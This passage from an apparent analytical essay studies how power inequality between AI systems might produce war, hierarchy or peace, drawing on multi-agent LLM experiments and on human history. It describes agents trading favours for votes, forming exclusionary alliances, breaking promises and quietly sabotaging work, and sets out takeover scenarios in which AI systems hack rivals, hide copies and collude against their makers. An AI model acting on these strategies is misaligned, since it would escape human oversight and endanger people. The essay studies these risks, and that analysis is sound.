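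Human kings took about $48 on average. Among the AI kings, Llama's came closest to this in the first round, taking $60, while GPT-4o's took $17.40, far less than people did. Borah concludes that GPT-4o's king behaved most like a person, but that conclusion relies on a human average of $18.16, which counts only what human kings took beyond the first $30. Comparing people with the AI kings' first round is also unfair to people, who had no later rounds to consider. In its last round, GPT-4o's king took more than the average human king.

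### Leaders whom the group can replace

A ruler has less freedom if its subordinates can remove it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of AI agents shared a renewable resource for up to six rounds. The leader proposed how much everyone should take and was the only one who could see what each agent took, but it could not force anyone to obey. The researchers gave the candidates different characters. For example, a competitive leader wanted more than the others, while a prosocial one valued the group's gains as well as its own.

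The table gives the average number of rounds that groups of eight GPT-4o agents survived when the instructions encouraged honesty.

| Leader | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 |
| None | 1.9 |
| Permanent, self-interested | 3.2 |
| Elected each round | 4.5 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 |

Elections helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often got no votes. They did not help groups that already had a permanent prosocial leader. The selfish leaders were following their instructions, so the experiment shows the damage such a leader can do but not how often power makes an agent selfish.

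Voters were much less effective in a game where the leader could punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five agents each received 20 tokens a round. Tokens put into a common fund grew by 60 percent, and all five agents shared the result equally. An agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. A manager could see who had contributed and could fine agents up to 30 tokens a round in total, but it paid a third of the amount it fined.

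Unequal power could make every agent richer in this game. If all five agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. Grok 3 contributed only 16 percent of the time without a manager, but always contributed with one. The manager could stop other agents from benefiting from the pool without contributing, whereas a king in Borah's game could only take from it.

Groups rarely replaced their managers, even though they voted every five rounds. Groups made up of one model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. The subordinates divided their votes among several challengers, which let the manager win with the largest single share. A leading AI system might likewise stay in charge of rivals that would prefer a different leader but cannot agree on one.

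Claude agents contributed about 20 tokens each under a Claude or Grok manager, but only 10 under a manager running on Qwen, a model that often broke its promises. They also contributed 10 when they had no manager, so the lower figure under Qwen isn't clear evidence of quiet resistance. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes. Both sides kept their word in only 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish. Agents in SCARCE honoured deals more reliably, perhaps because they tracked each other's reputations.

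Subordinates that can punish may still not retaliate. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in a similar contribution game could fine each other. Receiving fines in one round barely correlated with imposing them in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12 for every size of model), whereas people who receive fines often retaliate. A feud needs retaliation, so this is evidence against lasting conflict, but it is weak because the agents in the game had equal power and little to lose, and because the agents on Anthropic's server did retaliate when others undid their work.

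None of the experiments with a leader let subordinates leave the group, an option that could matter even if nobody used it. If a peasant could earn $15 a round elsewhere, its disagreement point would be $15, and a king that wanted it to stay would have to let it keep at least that much. A small AI system that runs on its rival's machines has this protection only if it can rent computers from another provider.

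### Private information and alliances

A system can also gain power by knowing more than its rivals. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong. In one of them, an agent exploits private information in bargaining. It knows the other side's limits, so it makes an opening offer close to them and tries to keep nearly all the gains from the deal. For example, a seller that would accept $60 and knows the buyer can pay at most $100 can open at $99 and refuse to move.

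Such knowledge may prevent fights while making deals more one-sided. In the earlier example of a rival that might have hidden backups, the leader's best offer was worth 0.87 to it on average but risked war. If the leader knew whether the backups existed, it could offer the least the rival would accept, either 0.05 or 0.35. The rival would never fight, and the leader would get 0.89 on average. The rival would be no better off, since the leader would keep everything saved by avoiding war.

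Alliances can create inequality between agents that start out equal. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for one graphics processor. Each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour one. The first 20 hours were cheap, and later hours cost more than the agents could afford. An agent that finished a job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. If no agent had used this power, each would have finished only its six-hour job.

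In four of six trials, A used its power to move C ahead of B, and it never helped B. A sometimes described this as "creating an ally" and sometimes as a way to disrupt its competitors without losing anything itself. C often helped A in return. When the alliance held, A and C finished both jobs and B finished nothing.

B could do nothing about this, because only an agent that had finished a job could change the queue. An $80 fee for each use of the power weakened the alliance. A still finished both jobs but then had no reason to pay for C's second turn, and B got the next place in the queue.

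## Unequal power among human groups as a guide

Experiments with AI agents last a few hours or a limited number of rounds, but historians can follow unequal human groups for centuries. States are a useful comparison because no higher authority enforces their agreements. Groups within one country are more like AI systems on shared hardware because the stronger group often controls institutions that the weaker group depends on.

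### Equal rivals and rising challengers

The teaching text *The Balance of Power and War* sets out the two main theories about which distribution of power leads to war. According to balance-of-power theory, rough equality keeps the peace. States have to protect themselves because there is no world government, and a state with far more power than the others can impose its will on them. According to power transition theory, war is most likely when a challenger approaches the strength of the dominant state, which has shaped the international order to suit itself. A weak state that dislikes this order has to put up with it, but a rising one may fight to change it.

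If one AI system has a thousand computers and its rival has ten, balance-of-power theory predicts that the larger system will attack, while power transition theory predicts peace until the smaller one has nearly caught up.

Daniel Geller's *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads* (1993) supports the second prediction. Geller examined 456 disputes between rival states from 1816 to 1986 and found that war was about twice as likely when the rivals had equal power, or were shifting towards it, as when one side had a large advantage. Because the study covers only rivals already in a dispute, it can show when disputes turn into wars, but not how often a weak state avoids a dispute by giving way at once.

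Great powers show the same pattern. In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, Moul (2003) argues that earlier studies produced weak evidence because they overlooked geography and alliances and treated nuclear deterrence as an ordinary balance of power. After correcting these problems, Moul finds very strong evidence that rough equality encouraged war between great powers in dispute.

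Power transition theory originally covered only the strongest states. *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* (1995) extends it to minor powers by assuming many local hierarchies, each with its own leader and challengers. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996) reports strong evidence that a revised version of the theory holds for major powers and some minor ones. If AI systems also form local hierarchies, a system with ten computers might be in more danger from a neighbour with twelve than from a distant one with a thousand.

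A large lead does not always tempt its holder to attack. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument, the leading AI system attacks because it expects to lose little if it fails, but the United States could have lost a great deal even in a war it won.

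### Why the statistics on states disagree

Researchers can get opposite answers about unequal power and conflict from the same records. *The Balance of Power and War* uses data on military confrontations between countries from 1816 to 2014. It measures power by a country's average share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and city dwellers. In one analysis, the stronger country in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation. The estimated odds that a country will start one are about 47 percent higher against an opponent with a hundredth of its power than against an equal. In the other analysis, which doesn't distinguish who starts a confrontation, unequal pairs have fewer of them.

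These findings can both be true, although the text presents them as contradictory and offers no explanation. Suppose 100 pairs of equally strong countries have ten confrontations, and each side starts five. If 100 unequal pairs have eight, and the stronger side starts six of them, then strong countries start more confrontations than countries facing an equal, but unequal pairs have fewer in total. For AI systems, this would mean the stronger system in an unequal pair is more likely to attack than the weaker one, but the pair is less likely to fight than two equals. Confrontations are also so rare that changing the balance of power hardly alters the predicted chance of one in absolute terms.

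When one country becomes more powerful, its risk of conflict with another can rise even though the two become more unequal. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, borrows a model in which contact between two places increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them. Larger countries can reach more of the world and have more reasons to get involved in it. Hegre finds that unequal pairs look less prone to conflict, but that when only one country grows, the added risk from its size outweighs the effect of inequality. An AI system that went from ten computers to a thousand would similarly come into contact with many more systems. A rival that still had ten computers might then give way more readily, but it might also have more disputes with the larger system.

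Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that equal power causes conflict. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up. Neighbours that became independent together often have similar power because they developed under similar conditions, and those conditions may also give them reasons to fight, such as unsettled borders. Gibler finds that the statistical link between equal power and military disputes disappears after accounting for how states entered the international system, using any of several measures. Gibler also finds no link between equal power and war, and notes political scientist Marc Hutchison's observation that most wars are between unequal states and coalitions.

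AI systems could produce the same misleading pattern. If a company launched several similar agents on one cluster, they would have equal power and also compete for the same processors. They might fight more often than unequal systems on separate networks, but competition for processors would be the cause. The agents on Anthropic's server were equal in power and also had incompatible instructions.

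Gibler's explanation depends on the relative power of states changing very little over time. The relative power of AI systems may change much faster, such as when one system gains a hundred times as many computers in a week. The commitment problem predicts that such shifts are the most dangerous, but we can learn little about them from data on states, which contain few close parallels.

National totals also ignore distance. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) notes that scholars still disagree about whether equality or a large advantage is more likely to trigger disputes, partly because they neglect the loss-of-strength gradient. This is the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for the decline in a country's power with distance from home. *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* explains that, in Boulding's theory, battles occur where the two sides can deploy similar strength. If an attacker can deploy more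 than the defender has, the defender should give in without fighting.

Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at home and loses 20 for every 1,000 kilometres its forces travel, while country B has a strength of 50 at home. If B is 1,000 kilometres away, A can bring 80 against it and B should yield. If B is 2,500 kilometres away, A can bring only 50, so the two may fight on equal terms although A is twice as strong at home. Some wars that count as unequal in the statistics may therefore have been fairly equal where the armies met.

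Physical distance matters little to an AI system that can send a command around the world in less than a second, but passwords, disconnected networks and human approvals do reduce its power over distant machines. A system with a thousand computers may be able to use only a few of them against a well-defended rival, in which case two systems that look very unequal could fight as equals.

Weaker states can also make better use of what they have. In *The Deficiency of Disparity*, Steinback and Childs (2023) examine three wars in which an outmatched side won or forced a stalemate: the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine. They attribute these results to readiness, military doctrine, geographic and political limits, and the difficulty of sending forces abroad. The three cases show that a large advantage does not guarantee victory, but because they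 were chosen for their outcome, they cannot show how often the stronger side fails to win.

### Inequality between ethnic groups and civil war

Early statistical studies of civil war found no effect of inequality. They mostly used the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly income is spread among individuals. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014) that such measures miss the political and economic exclusion of whole groups. Two countries can have the same Gini coefficient even if one has rich and poor people in every ethnic group and the other has nearly all its poor in one group. That group could unite against the rest much more easily than poor people scattered through the population.

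Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, tested the effect of inequality between ethnic groups on civil war worldwide. They estimated each group's wealth per person by laying maps of where ethnic groups live over a grid of economic output in 1990. They recorded which groups had links to rebels that began fighting the government between 1991 and 2005, and whether each group had a share of national executive power. They left out groups that dominated the government, since these could not rebel against themselves.

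Both poor and rich groups were more likely to fight than groups near their country's average. In Yugoslavia, for example, the Albanians of Kosovo were among the poorest groups and the Slovenes among the richest, and both had links to rebels in the 1990s. A poor group may want to leave a country that neglects it, while a rich one may resent paying for poorer regions. The next table converts the main model's estimates into odds of civil war relative to a group of average wealth that shares power, with everything else equal.

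| Group's wealth per person | Shares power | Excluded from power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the country's average | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Half or double the average | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| A third or triple the average | 8.1 | 26 |

These effects are large, but they depend on the sample. The main model leaves out groups of fewer than 500,000 people because the wealth estimates for small groups are unreliable. With those groups included, and without controlling for exclusion from power, having half or double the average wealth raises the odds of conflict by only 38 percent. The larger sample has 52 outbreaks of conflict in 6,438 group-years (one group observed for one year), so Cederman and colleagues urge caution. The link between unequal wealth and conflict held when they removed groups already at war in 1990, whose poverty might have resulted from the fighting. It appeared clearly for wars over territory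 but not for wars over control of the government.

The same study allows a rough test of unequal power by comparing each group's population with that of the group or groups in government. In one version of the model, the odds of war are highest when an excluded group makes up about 37 percent of the two sides' combined population, at about 2.6 times the odds for a group that makes up 1 percent. A very small group has little hope of winning, and a large one may get concessions without fighting. However, this pattern disappears in some other versions, including one that goes back to 1946.

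An AI system with ten computers facing a rival with a thousand would be near the 1 percent end of that scale. If the pattern held for AI systems, the danger would grow as the smaller system gained computers, up to a point.

Countries with more excluded groups also had fewer new conflicts per group. One explanation is that a government facing many groups refuses to concede to any of them, because the others would then make demands too. Cederman and colleagues give the example of Moscow's hard line against the Chechens. A leading AI system with many subordinates might likewise fight a destructive war over a few computers to deter the others from resisting, though the first subordinate to resist would gain nothing from the peace that followed.

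Whether the link between inequality and civil war applies to AI systems depends partly on what causes it. Cederman and colleagues believe that people compare their group with others, resent what they see as injustice and organise against it, though they did not measure resentment directly. AI systems might learn similar behaviour from human writing, but nobody has shown that they form lasting group identities and rebel over unfair shares. An explanation based on bargaining would apply to them more easily. Powell traces the risk of war to a mismatch between a side's power and the benefits it receives, and a wealthy group with no share in government may have such a mismatch. Bargaining explains less well why poor groups also fought more often.

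*Triangulating horizontal inequality* (Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann, 2015) acknowledges that the link between group inequality and civil war is still controversial, partly because researchers find such inequality hard to define and measure. In Myanmar, for example, the economic data showed hardly any difference between regions that were in fact very unequal.

### Long domination with little open revolt

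Most unequal groups are not at war in any given year. In the main model, about 53 percent of group-years, or roughly 2,100, involve a group excluded from power. The model includes 42 outbreaks of war, so even if excluded groups had started all of them, a new war would have begun in only 2 percent of those group-years.

Some hierarchies have lasted for centuries. Sparta conquered Messenia, a region of southern Greece, in the eighth and seventh centuries BC and forced its people to work as helots, farm laborers bound to the land. The helots far outnumbered Spartan citizens. They launched a major revolt after an earthquake in about 464 BC, but Sparta kept control for roughly another century, until an army from the rival city of Thebes freed Messenia in 369 BC.

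To keep this peace, Sparta had to keep devoting resources to maintaining its advantage, like the stronger animal in Cant and Young's model of one-sided peace. Spartan citizens trained as soldiers for much of their lives, partly to keep the helots down. According to Plutarch, Sparta's leaders also declared war on the helots every year so that Spartans could kill them without religious guilt.

Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, yet large revolts had been rare. In the best known, Nat Turner's 1831 revolt in Virginia, rebels killed about 55 white people, and militias crushed the uprising within days. Enslaved people had good reasons not to revolt openly, since their owners had more weapons, could call on the state for help and punished whole communities after an uprising.

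Many enslaved people who never openly revolted still resisted by working slowly, breaking tools or running away. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott described similar resistance among poor rice farmers in a Malaysian village. They stole small amounts of grain, worked slowly and gossiped about the rich, but avoided confrontations they would lose. Each act took little effort, and a landlord could seldom prove who was responsible.

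Some acts of covert resistance are wasteful enough to count as conflict, so extreme inequality could produce a lasting conflict without open war. An AI system that cleaned data for a stronger one could deliberately do the work badly or keep some of the computing power for itself. If the weaker system did 10 percent less than it could, the stronger one might not notice unless it had a similar system for comparison. The stronger system could respond by checking everything twice, which would waste still more.

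Weak groups probably submitted quietly less often than historical records suggest. The dominant side wrote most of the records, and officials had reasons to leave out unrest. Groups that fought and disappeared also left fewer records than those that survived under foreign rule.

### What weakens human hierarchies

Human hierarchies have weaknesses that AI hierarchies may lack. The table lists five of them and separates the claims supported by evidence about AI from those supported only by argument.

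| Weakness of human hierarchies | Does it apply between AI systems? | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest can kill the strongest | In part | Weak attackers can break into strong organisations | A system with many copies is hard to destroy |
| Subordinates can unite | Possibly | Agents form large groups and alliances | The leader may be able to read their messages |
| Rulers die | Not in the same way | Companies replace models often | A system free of human control could keep copying itself |
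| Rulers need labour | Weakly | Programs have evicted rivals instead of using them | A leader can do the work with its own copies |
| Techniques spread | Yes, for now | Rivals match leading products within months | A system that hides its methods would be harder to copy |

### Whether the weakest could kill the strongest

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". A weak person can do so by plotting in secret or by joining others who face the same danger. Everyone has one body and has to sleep, so even a king depends on guards. Hobbes thought this equality led to war. People with equal hope of getting what they want become enemies when they want the same thing, and each has reason to strike first for safety.

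Weak AI systems may be able to hurt strong ones, since OpenAI's agents needed little authority or equipment to get into Hugging Face's systems. But destroying an AI system that runs on many machines is harder than breaking into one machine. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of disabling each copy of a rival, and the chances were independent, it would disable all of a hundred copies only about 0.003 percent of the time.

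The larger AI system's copies might not be independent, because they could share a flaw or rely on one password server. A smaller system could then threaten the larger one with a single attack, much as one person can threaten another's body. Nobody has seen one AI system try to destroy every copy of another, so this part of the comparison rests on argument rather than observation.

If the larger system had no such weak point, Hobbes's reasoning would predict less war between the two. The smaller system could not win, and striking first would not make it safe. It would have to accept whatever terms it was offered, unless they left it with nothing to lose.

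### Whether subordinates could unite

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that coalitions kept many small human societies fairly equal. In the hunter-gatherer bands he studied, the group ridiculed and disobeyed people who tried to dominate the others. It might also abandon them or, in extreme cases, kill them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the ordinary members together dominated anyone who tried to rule. Weapons helped, since several people with spears could kill a much stronger man at little risk to themselves.

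Such coalitions have been less successful in larger societies. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that power in any large organisation ends up with a few people, even if its rules are democratic. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, a member of a large group of equals has little reason to try to gain power, because the others combined have far more. Players try hardest when they already have about as much power as all their competitors combined, so the concentration of power does not correct itself.

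For example, if ten AI systems had a hundred computers each, each system's competitors would have nine hundred in total. If one system had nine hundred and the other nine still had a hundred each, it would be evenly matched with the rest combined and would have the strongest incentive to grow. The model uses the competitors' total power and does not show whether they would act together.

AI agents can form groups, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face and in SCARCE, but none of these groups overthrew a stronger AI system by force. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, subordinates rarely even managed to vote a manager out.

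Hunter-gatherers could plan against a bully while he was out of earshot. Subordinate AI systems that run on the leader's machines might have no private channel, and the leader could read their messages or look for signs of a plot in their internal workings. An AI leader could also use copies of itself where a human ruler relies on guards and officials, though copies with different instructions have turned on each other. Systems on independent hardware would have a better chance of uniting, since the leader could not simply read their messages or shut them down.

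### Death and succession

A ruler's death creates an opening for rivals. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones in states where the eldest son inherited. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that a clear heir gives the elite a reason to stay loyal, because they expect the heir to reward them after the ruler dies. A young son also has time to wait for the throne, while a ruler's brother may be too old to wait.

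An AI system could avoid the problem of death by copying itself exactly, as the argument for lock-in assumes. But the European rule of succession worked because there was only one eldest son. A thousand identical copies would have equal claims, so the system would need another way to settle which copy was in charge.

AI systems now lose their positions much faster than kings did, since newer models soon overtake them and companies regularly withdraw old ones. But people make these replacements, so the replacements are evidence about AI systems under human control. A dominant system that controlled its own hardware could refuse to be replaced, but it might also want to build a more capable successor. Like a ruler with an heir, it would then face the problem of whether its successor would pursue the same goals.

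Removing death might also matter less than it seems, because death often ends a person's rule but much less reliably ends one group's rule over another. The hierarchy in Messenia outlived many generations of Spartan kings because citizens who benefited from it kept it going.

### Rulers' need for labour

Rulers usually need the people they dominate. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348–50, which left landowners short of workers. Parliament tried to hold wages at their earlier level, but wages rose over the following decades, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500.

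Scarce labour does not always free workers. In much of eastern Europe, landlords bound peasants to the land more tightly over the next few centuries. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that landowners have most reason to use force when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, since free workers could demand high wages or start their own farms. The outcome depends on whether landowners can get the government to stop workers from leaving. The need for labour therefore gives rulers a reason to keep their subjects captive as well as alive.

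Sparta needed people to farm Messenia. An AI system that seized a rival's computers would have much less need for the rival, because it could delete the rival and run copies of itself on the same machines. Mirai and the agents in ClashBench did something similar, but they took over single machines or resources, so they are only weak evidence about how a dominant system would treat a whole rival.

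A weaker system could still be useful if it had a skill the leader lacked. In human history, a conqueror who wanted a craftsman's skill generally had to keep the craftsman. An AI leader might be able to copy the weaker system's file and run the copy under its own control, which would remove the original's bargaining power. The weaker system would be safer if its value came from something the leader could not copy, such as a human owner's permission to use a particular network.

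### The spread of techniques

A military advantage shrinks as others acquire the same weapons. In New Zealand, the Ngāpuhi people of the far north traded for muskets earlier than most other Māori groups. Their leader Hongi Hika returned from a trip to England and Australia in 1821 with several hundred more, and Ngāpuhi war parties then killed or enslaved thousands of people farther south. Other groups rushed to buy muskets. By the late 1830s most had them, attacks had become much riskier, and the fighting had died down.

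This case does not fit the finding that equal power encourages war. The worst attacks came when the inequality was greatest, and peace returned as the two sides became more equal. The early lead in muskets also set off a race for weapons, and groups that had just bought muskets used them to avenge old grievances or to attack neighbours that had none. The lead was temporary, but many of the groups attacked first never recovered their land.

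Ngāpuhi kept their advantage for around a decade. Techniques spread much faster between today's AI companies, and followers usually match leading products within months. A system that hid its methods and had no customers would be harder to imitate.

Groups cut off from others may not catch up with them in time. In 1835, about 900 people from two Māori groups that had fled earlier fighting sailed with muskets to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had few weapons and a long-standing law against killing. They met and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers killed around 300 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. An AI system on an isolated network could be in a similar position, because the isolation that protected it from attack would also keep it from learning how its rivals had improved.

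## How a conflict between AI systems would end

The fighting that muskets set off in New Zealand died down within about two decades. Other wars between very unequal sides have lasted much longer, so a conflict between unequal AI systems might also last. A war tends to last when neither side can win, neither can trust a settlement, and both can replace what they lose.

### How weak rebels keep a war going for decades

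Fearon's *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004) covers 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. A quarter lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least 12. By 2000, Naga and other minority rebels in northeast India had been fighting one of the world's largest states for 48 years. The table gives estimated median lengths for four kinds of war. In a "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority fights over land or resources with a state that backs settlers from the majority.

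| Kind of war | Number | Median length | Median for all other wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup or popular revolution | 22 | 2.1 years | 9.0 years |
| Anti-colonial | 13 | 4.7 years | 7.6 years |
| Sons of the soil | 21 | 23.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Rebels funded by contraband, such as diamonds or cocaine | 17 | 28.1 years | 6.0 years |

Fearon found these patterns by sorting the wars by length and looking for what the long ones had in common, so the patterns still need testing on other wars. The contraband figure is the least certain because 10 of those 17 wars were unfinished. Smuggling may also be a result of long wars rather than a cause, if rebels turn to it after surviving for long enough.

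Coups end quickly because the plotters lose unless soldiers and officials rush to join them. Guerrillas can avoid a decisive battle for years. Fearon's model represents this difference with two numbers, the chance that the stronger side wins in a given year (b) and the chance that the weaker side does (a). The average war lasts 1/(a + b) years, so its length depends on the combined chance that either side wins, not on how unequal those chances are.

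Inequality affects whether the weaker side keeps fighting. If that side expects to get nothing in peacetime, it fights on as long as its yearly losses from fighting are below d × a/(1 − d). Here a is its chance each year of winning control of the territory, control is worth 1 a year, and d is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. The next table uses invented probabilities and sets d at 0.95.

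| Stronger side's yearly chance of winning | Weaker side's yearly chance | Average length | Highest yearly cost the weaker side will bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 2 years | 1.9 |
| 4% | 1% | 20 years | 0.19 |
| 4.95% | 0.05% | 20 years | 0.01 |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 100 years | 0.002 |

A system with ten computers facing one with a thousand would probably belong in the last two rows. It would give up unless it lost almost nothing by fighting. But if fighting brings in money, as it does for rebels who sell diamonds, the weaker side may continue with no chance of winning. An AI system that stole computing time from its rival and used it to earn money could be in the same position.

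Both sides in Fearon's model would prefer a settlement. Rebels start fighting when a crisis temporarily weakens the government, which would then like to end the war by offering their region self-rule. But the rebels expect the government to take self-rule back once it recovers. Income from smuggling makes a deal harder to reach, because rebels who profit from the war demand more for peace, and the more the government concedes, the more it gains by breaking its word later.

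Peace deals in civil wars usually require the rebels to disband. Fearon and Laitin's *Civil War Termination* points out that two states keep their armies after a peace deal, so each can still resist if the other breaks it, whereas rebels who disband lose their leverage. An AI system that had to delete its hidden copies in return for peace would be in the rebels' position. It could trust a deal more easily if it kept the copies, but the leading system would then face a rival that could start fighting again.

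A war may also last long because nobody could have settled it early. Powell suggests in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that opponents who would accept modest concessions make peace near the start, and that fighting continues when one side concludes it cannot or will not satisfy the other. In Powell's *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (2012), the two sides fight while power is shifting rapidly, make deals when it shifts slowly, and resume fighting if the shift speeds up again. AI systems might follow this pattern with each new generation of models, and the fighting should stop if their growth levelled off.

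Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that destruction can end a war by leaving less to fight over. By the time peace comes, though, both sides may have lost more than what they were fighting over was worth. Destruction would be a slow way to end a war between AI systems that could restore deleted copies and rent new machines. Cutting off their supplies might work faster. In a study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, Fearon and Laitin found that changes in foreign support were associated with the end of fighting. For AI systems, the equivalent of foreign support is access to other people's computers.

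### Four possible endings

A conflict between AI systems could end in one of four ways, and only the last involves continuous fighting.

| Ending | Main condition | How unequal the systems can be | Does fighting last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system rules | It wins before its rivals can recover or unite | Extremely | No |
| Several deter each other | Each can hit back after an attack | Moderately | Not while deterrence holds |
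| Rivals merge or build a joint successor | Each can check what the new system will do | Very in computers, but not in understanding | No |
| Copies of the loser keep fighting | They spread as fast as the winner removes them | Extremely | Yes |

### One system rules

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A singleton could also form without a war if every powerful system came to share the same values or enforce the same moral code.

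Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. Surveillance and similar technologies might make it permanent by preventing any challenge from within. If one AI system became a singleton by force, the greatest possible inequality of power would have ended the conflict rather than prolonged it.

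The first AI system to start improving itself would have to get far ahead before its rivals did the same. Millidge argues that its abilities must therefore double in much less time than the length of its lead. If its power doubled every month, a six-month lead would make it 64 times as powerful as its closest rival, but if its power doubled every six months, it would be only twice as powerful. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader that had to train each successor from scratch could train one or two during a six-month lead.

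The leader would also have to use its skill to take control before the others caught up. Millidge considers hacking the quickest way, because a leader that broke into a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or plant errors that nobody notices. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take more than a few months.

If a leading AI system could grow faster than its rivals and absorb them one by one, it might not need a single decisive attack to win. Millidge thinks AI systems could keep growing past the size at which human organisations slow down, because their parts could share the same aims and exchange information far faster than people can.

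### Several systems deter each other

Weaker systems have a reason to unite before such a leader absorbs them. Millidge compares them to people playing strategy games such as Civilization, in which land and production each bring more of the other. Against computer opponents, the strongest player usually extends its lead until it wins, but human opponents anticipate this and unite against the leader.

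Suppose the leading AI system has 300 computers and five rivals have 100 each. The leader can defeat any one rival, but three together match it and all five together are stronger. Millidge expects conflict to end with a small group of powerful AI systems divided into coalitions of roughly equal strength, unless growth is extremely fast. If the leader had 1,000 computers and each rival had ten, it would take a hundred rivals to match it, so coalitions protect weaker systems most when the initial inequality is moderate.

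In Millidge's experience, these games usually end with two balanced coalitions in "eternal war with one another". Such a conflict would last because the coalitions had removed the inequality between the sides. Millidge suggests that AI systems could escape this stalemate because, unlike players trying to win a game, they need not care only about relative power. They could agree to divide resources in proportion to their strength.

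The games make alliances look easier than they are. Players can talk to each other instantly, but past empires, Millidge notes, communicated slowly and often had aims other than relative power. Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) finds strong pressures that make coalitions unstable and make it hard to predict which side a third party will join. The third party may even profit while the others fight. For example, an AI system that rented computing power to both sides might prefer a long war to a balanced peace.

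A world of several powerful systems also depends on deterring attacks. An attack is a bad choice if others are likely to notice it, can work out who was responsible, and can still punish the attacker. Suppose a system would gain 10 by seizing a rival's machines unnoticed but lose 40 if caught. It does better to leave the machines alone if its chance of being caught is above 20 percent.

Large attacks are harder to hide than small ones. If each stolen machine had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the thief, a thief that stole 10 machines would have about a 10 percent chance of being exposed, and one that stole 300 would have about a 95 percent chance. Deterrence could therefore prevent an all-out attack while small thefts continued.

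Critics reply that a superintelligent system could attack its rivals without facing effective retaliation. It could invent a weapon its rivals had not imagined and build it underground or in space, where they could not watch. It would need no human accomplices who might reveal the plan, and it could keep enough hidden copies of itself that retaliation would hardly matter.

This reply is strongest if one system becomes superintelligent well before the rest. If several did so at about the same time, the victim could have secret weapons and hidden copies too, and the attacker could not be sure of destroying them. An enforceable agreement not to build superintelligence might also preserve deterrence. But deterrence that works between today's systems could fail quickly if one of them gained abilities the others did not understand.

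### Rivals merge or build a joint successor

Two systems that cannot trust each other's promises could build a third to enforce them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems reach a compromise and create a joint successor called Consensus-1. The peace holds, but Consensus-1 later uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone.

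The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race. An American system, Agent-4, has developed goals opposed to its makers'. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, then joins forces with the Chinese system Deep-1. The two combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one interdependent organisation. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither is ever able to.

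Agent-4 and its partner, by then called Deep-2, later confront Elara-3, a stronger American system that is loyal to people. They estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, but in the settlement Deep-2 gets 50 percent of outer space and Agent-4 gets 25 percent. Elara-3 accepts the remaining 25 percent because a war would kill many people and because it prefers a small, safe share to a gamble.

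In the simple bargaining model, a side with a 90 percent chance of winning a war would let the weaker side have 75 percent of the prize and accept 25 percent itself only if fighting would cause it losses worth at least 65 percent of the prize. Few AI systems that cared nothing for human lives would consider their losses that large, so a settlement between two such systems would probably give the weaker one much less than 75 percent.

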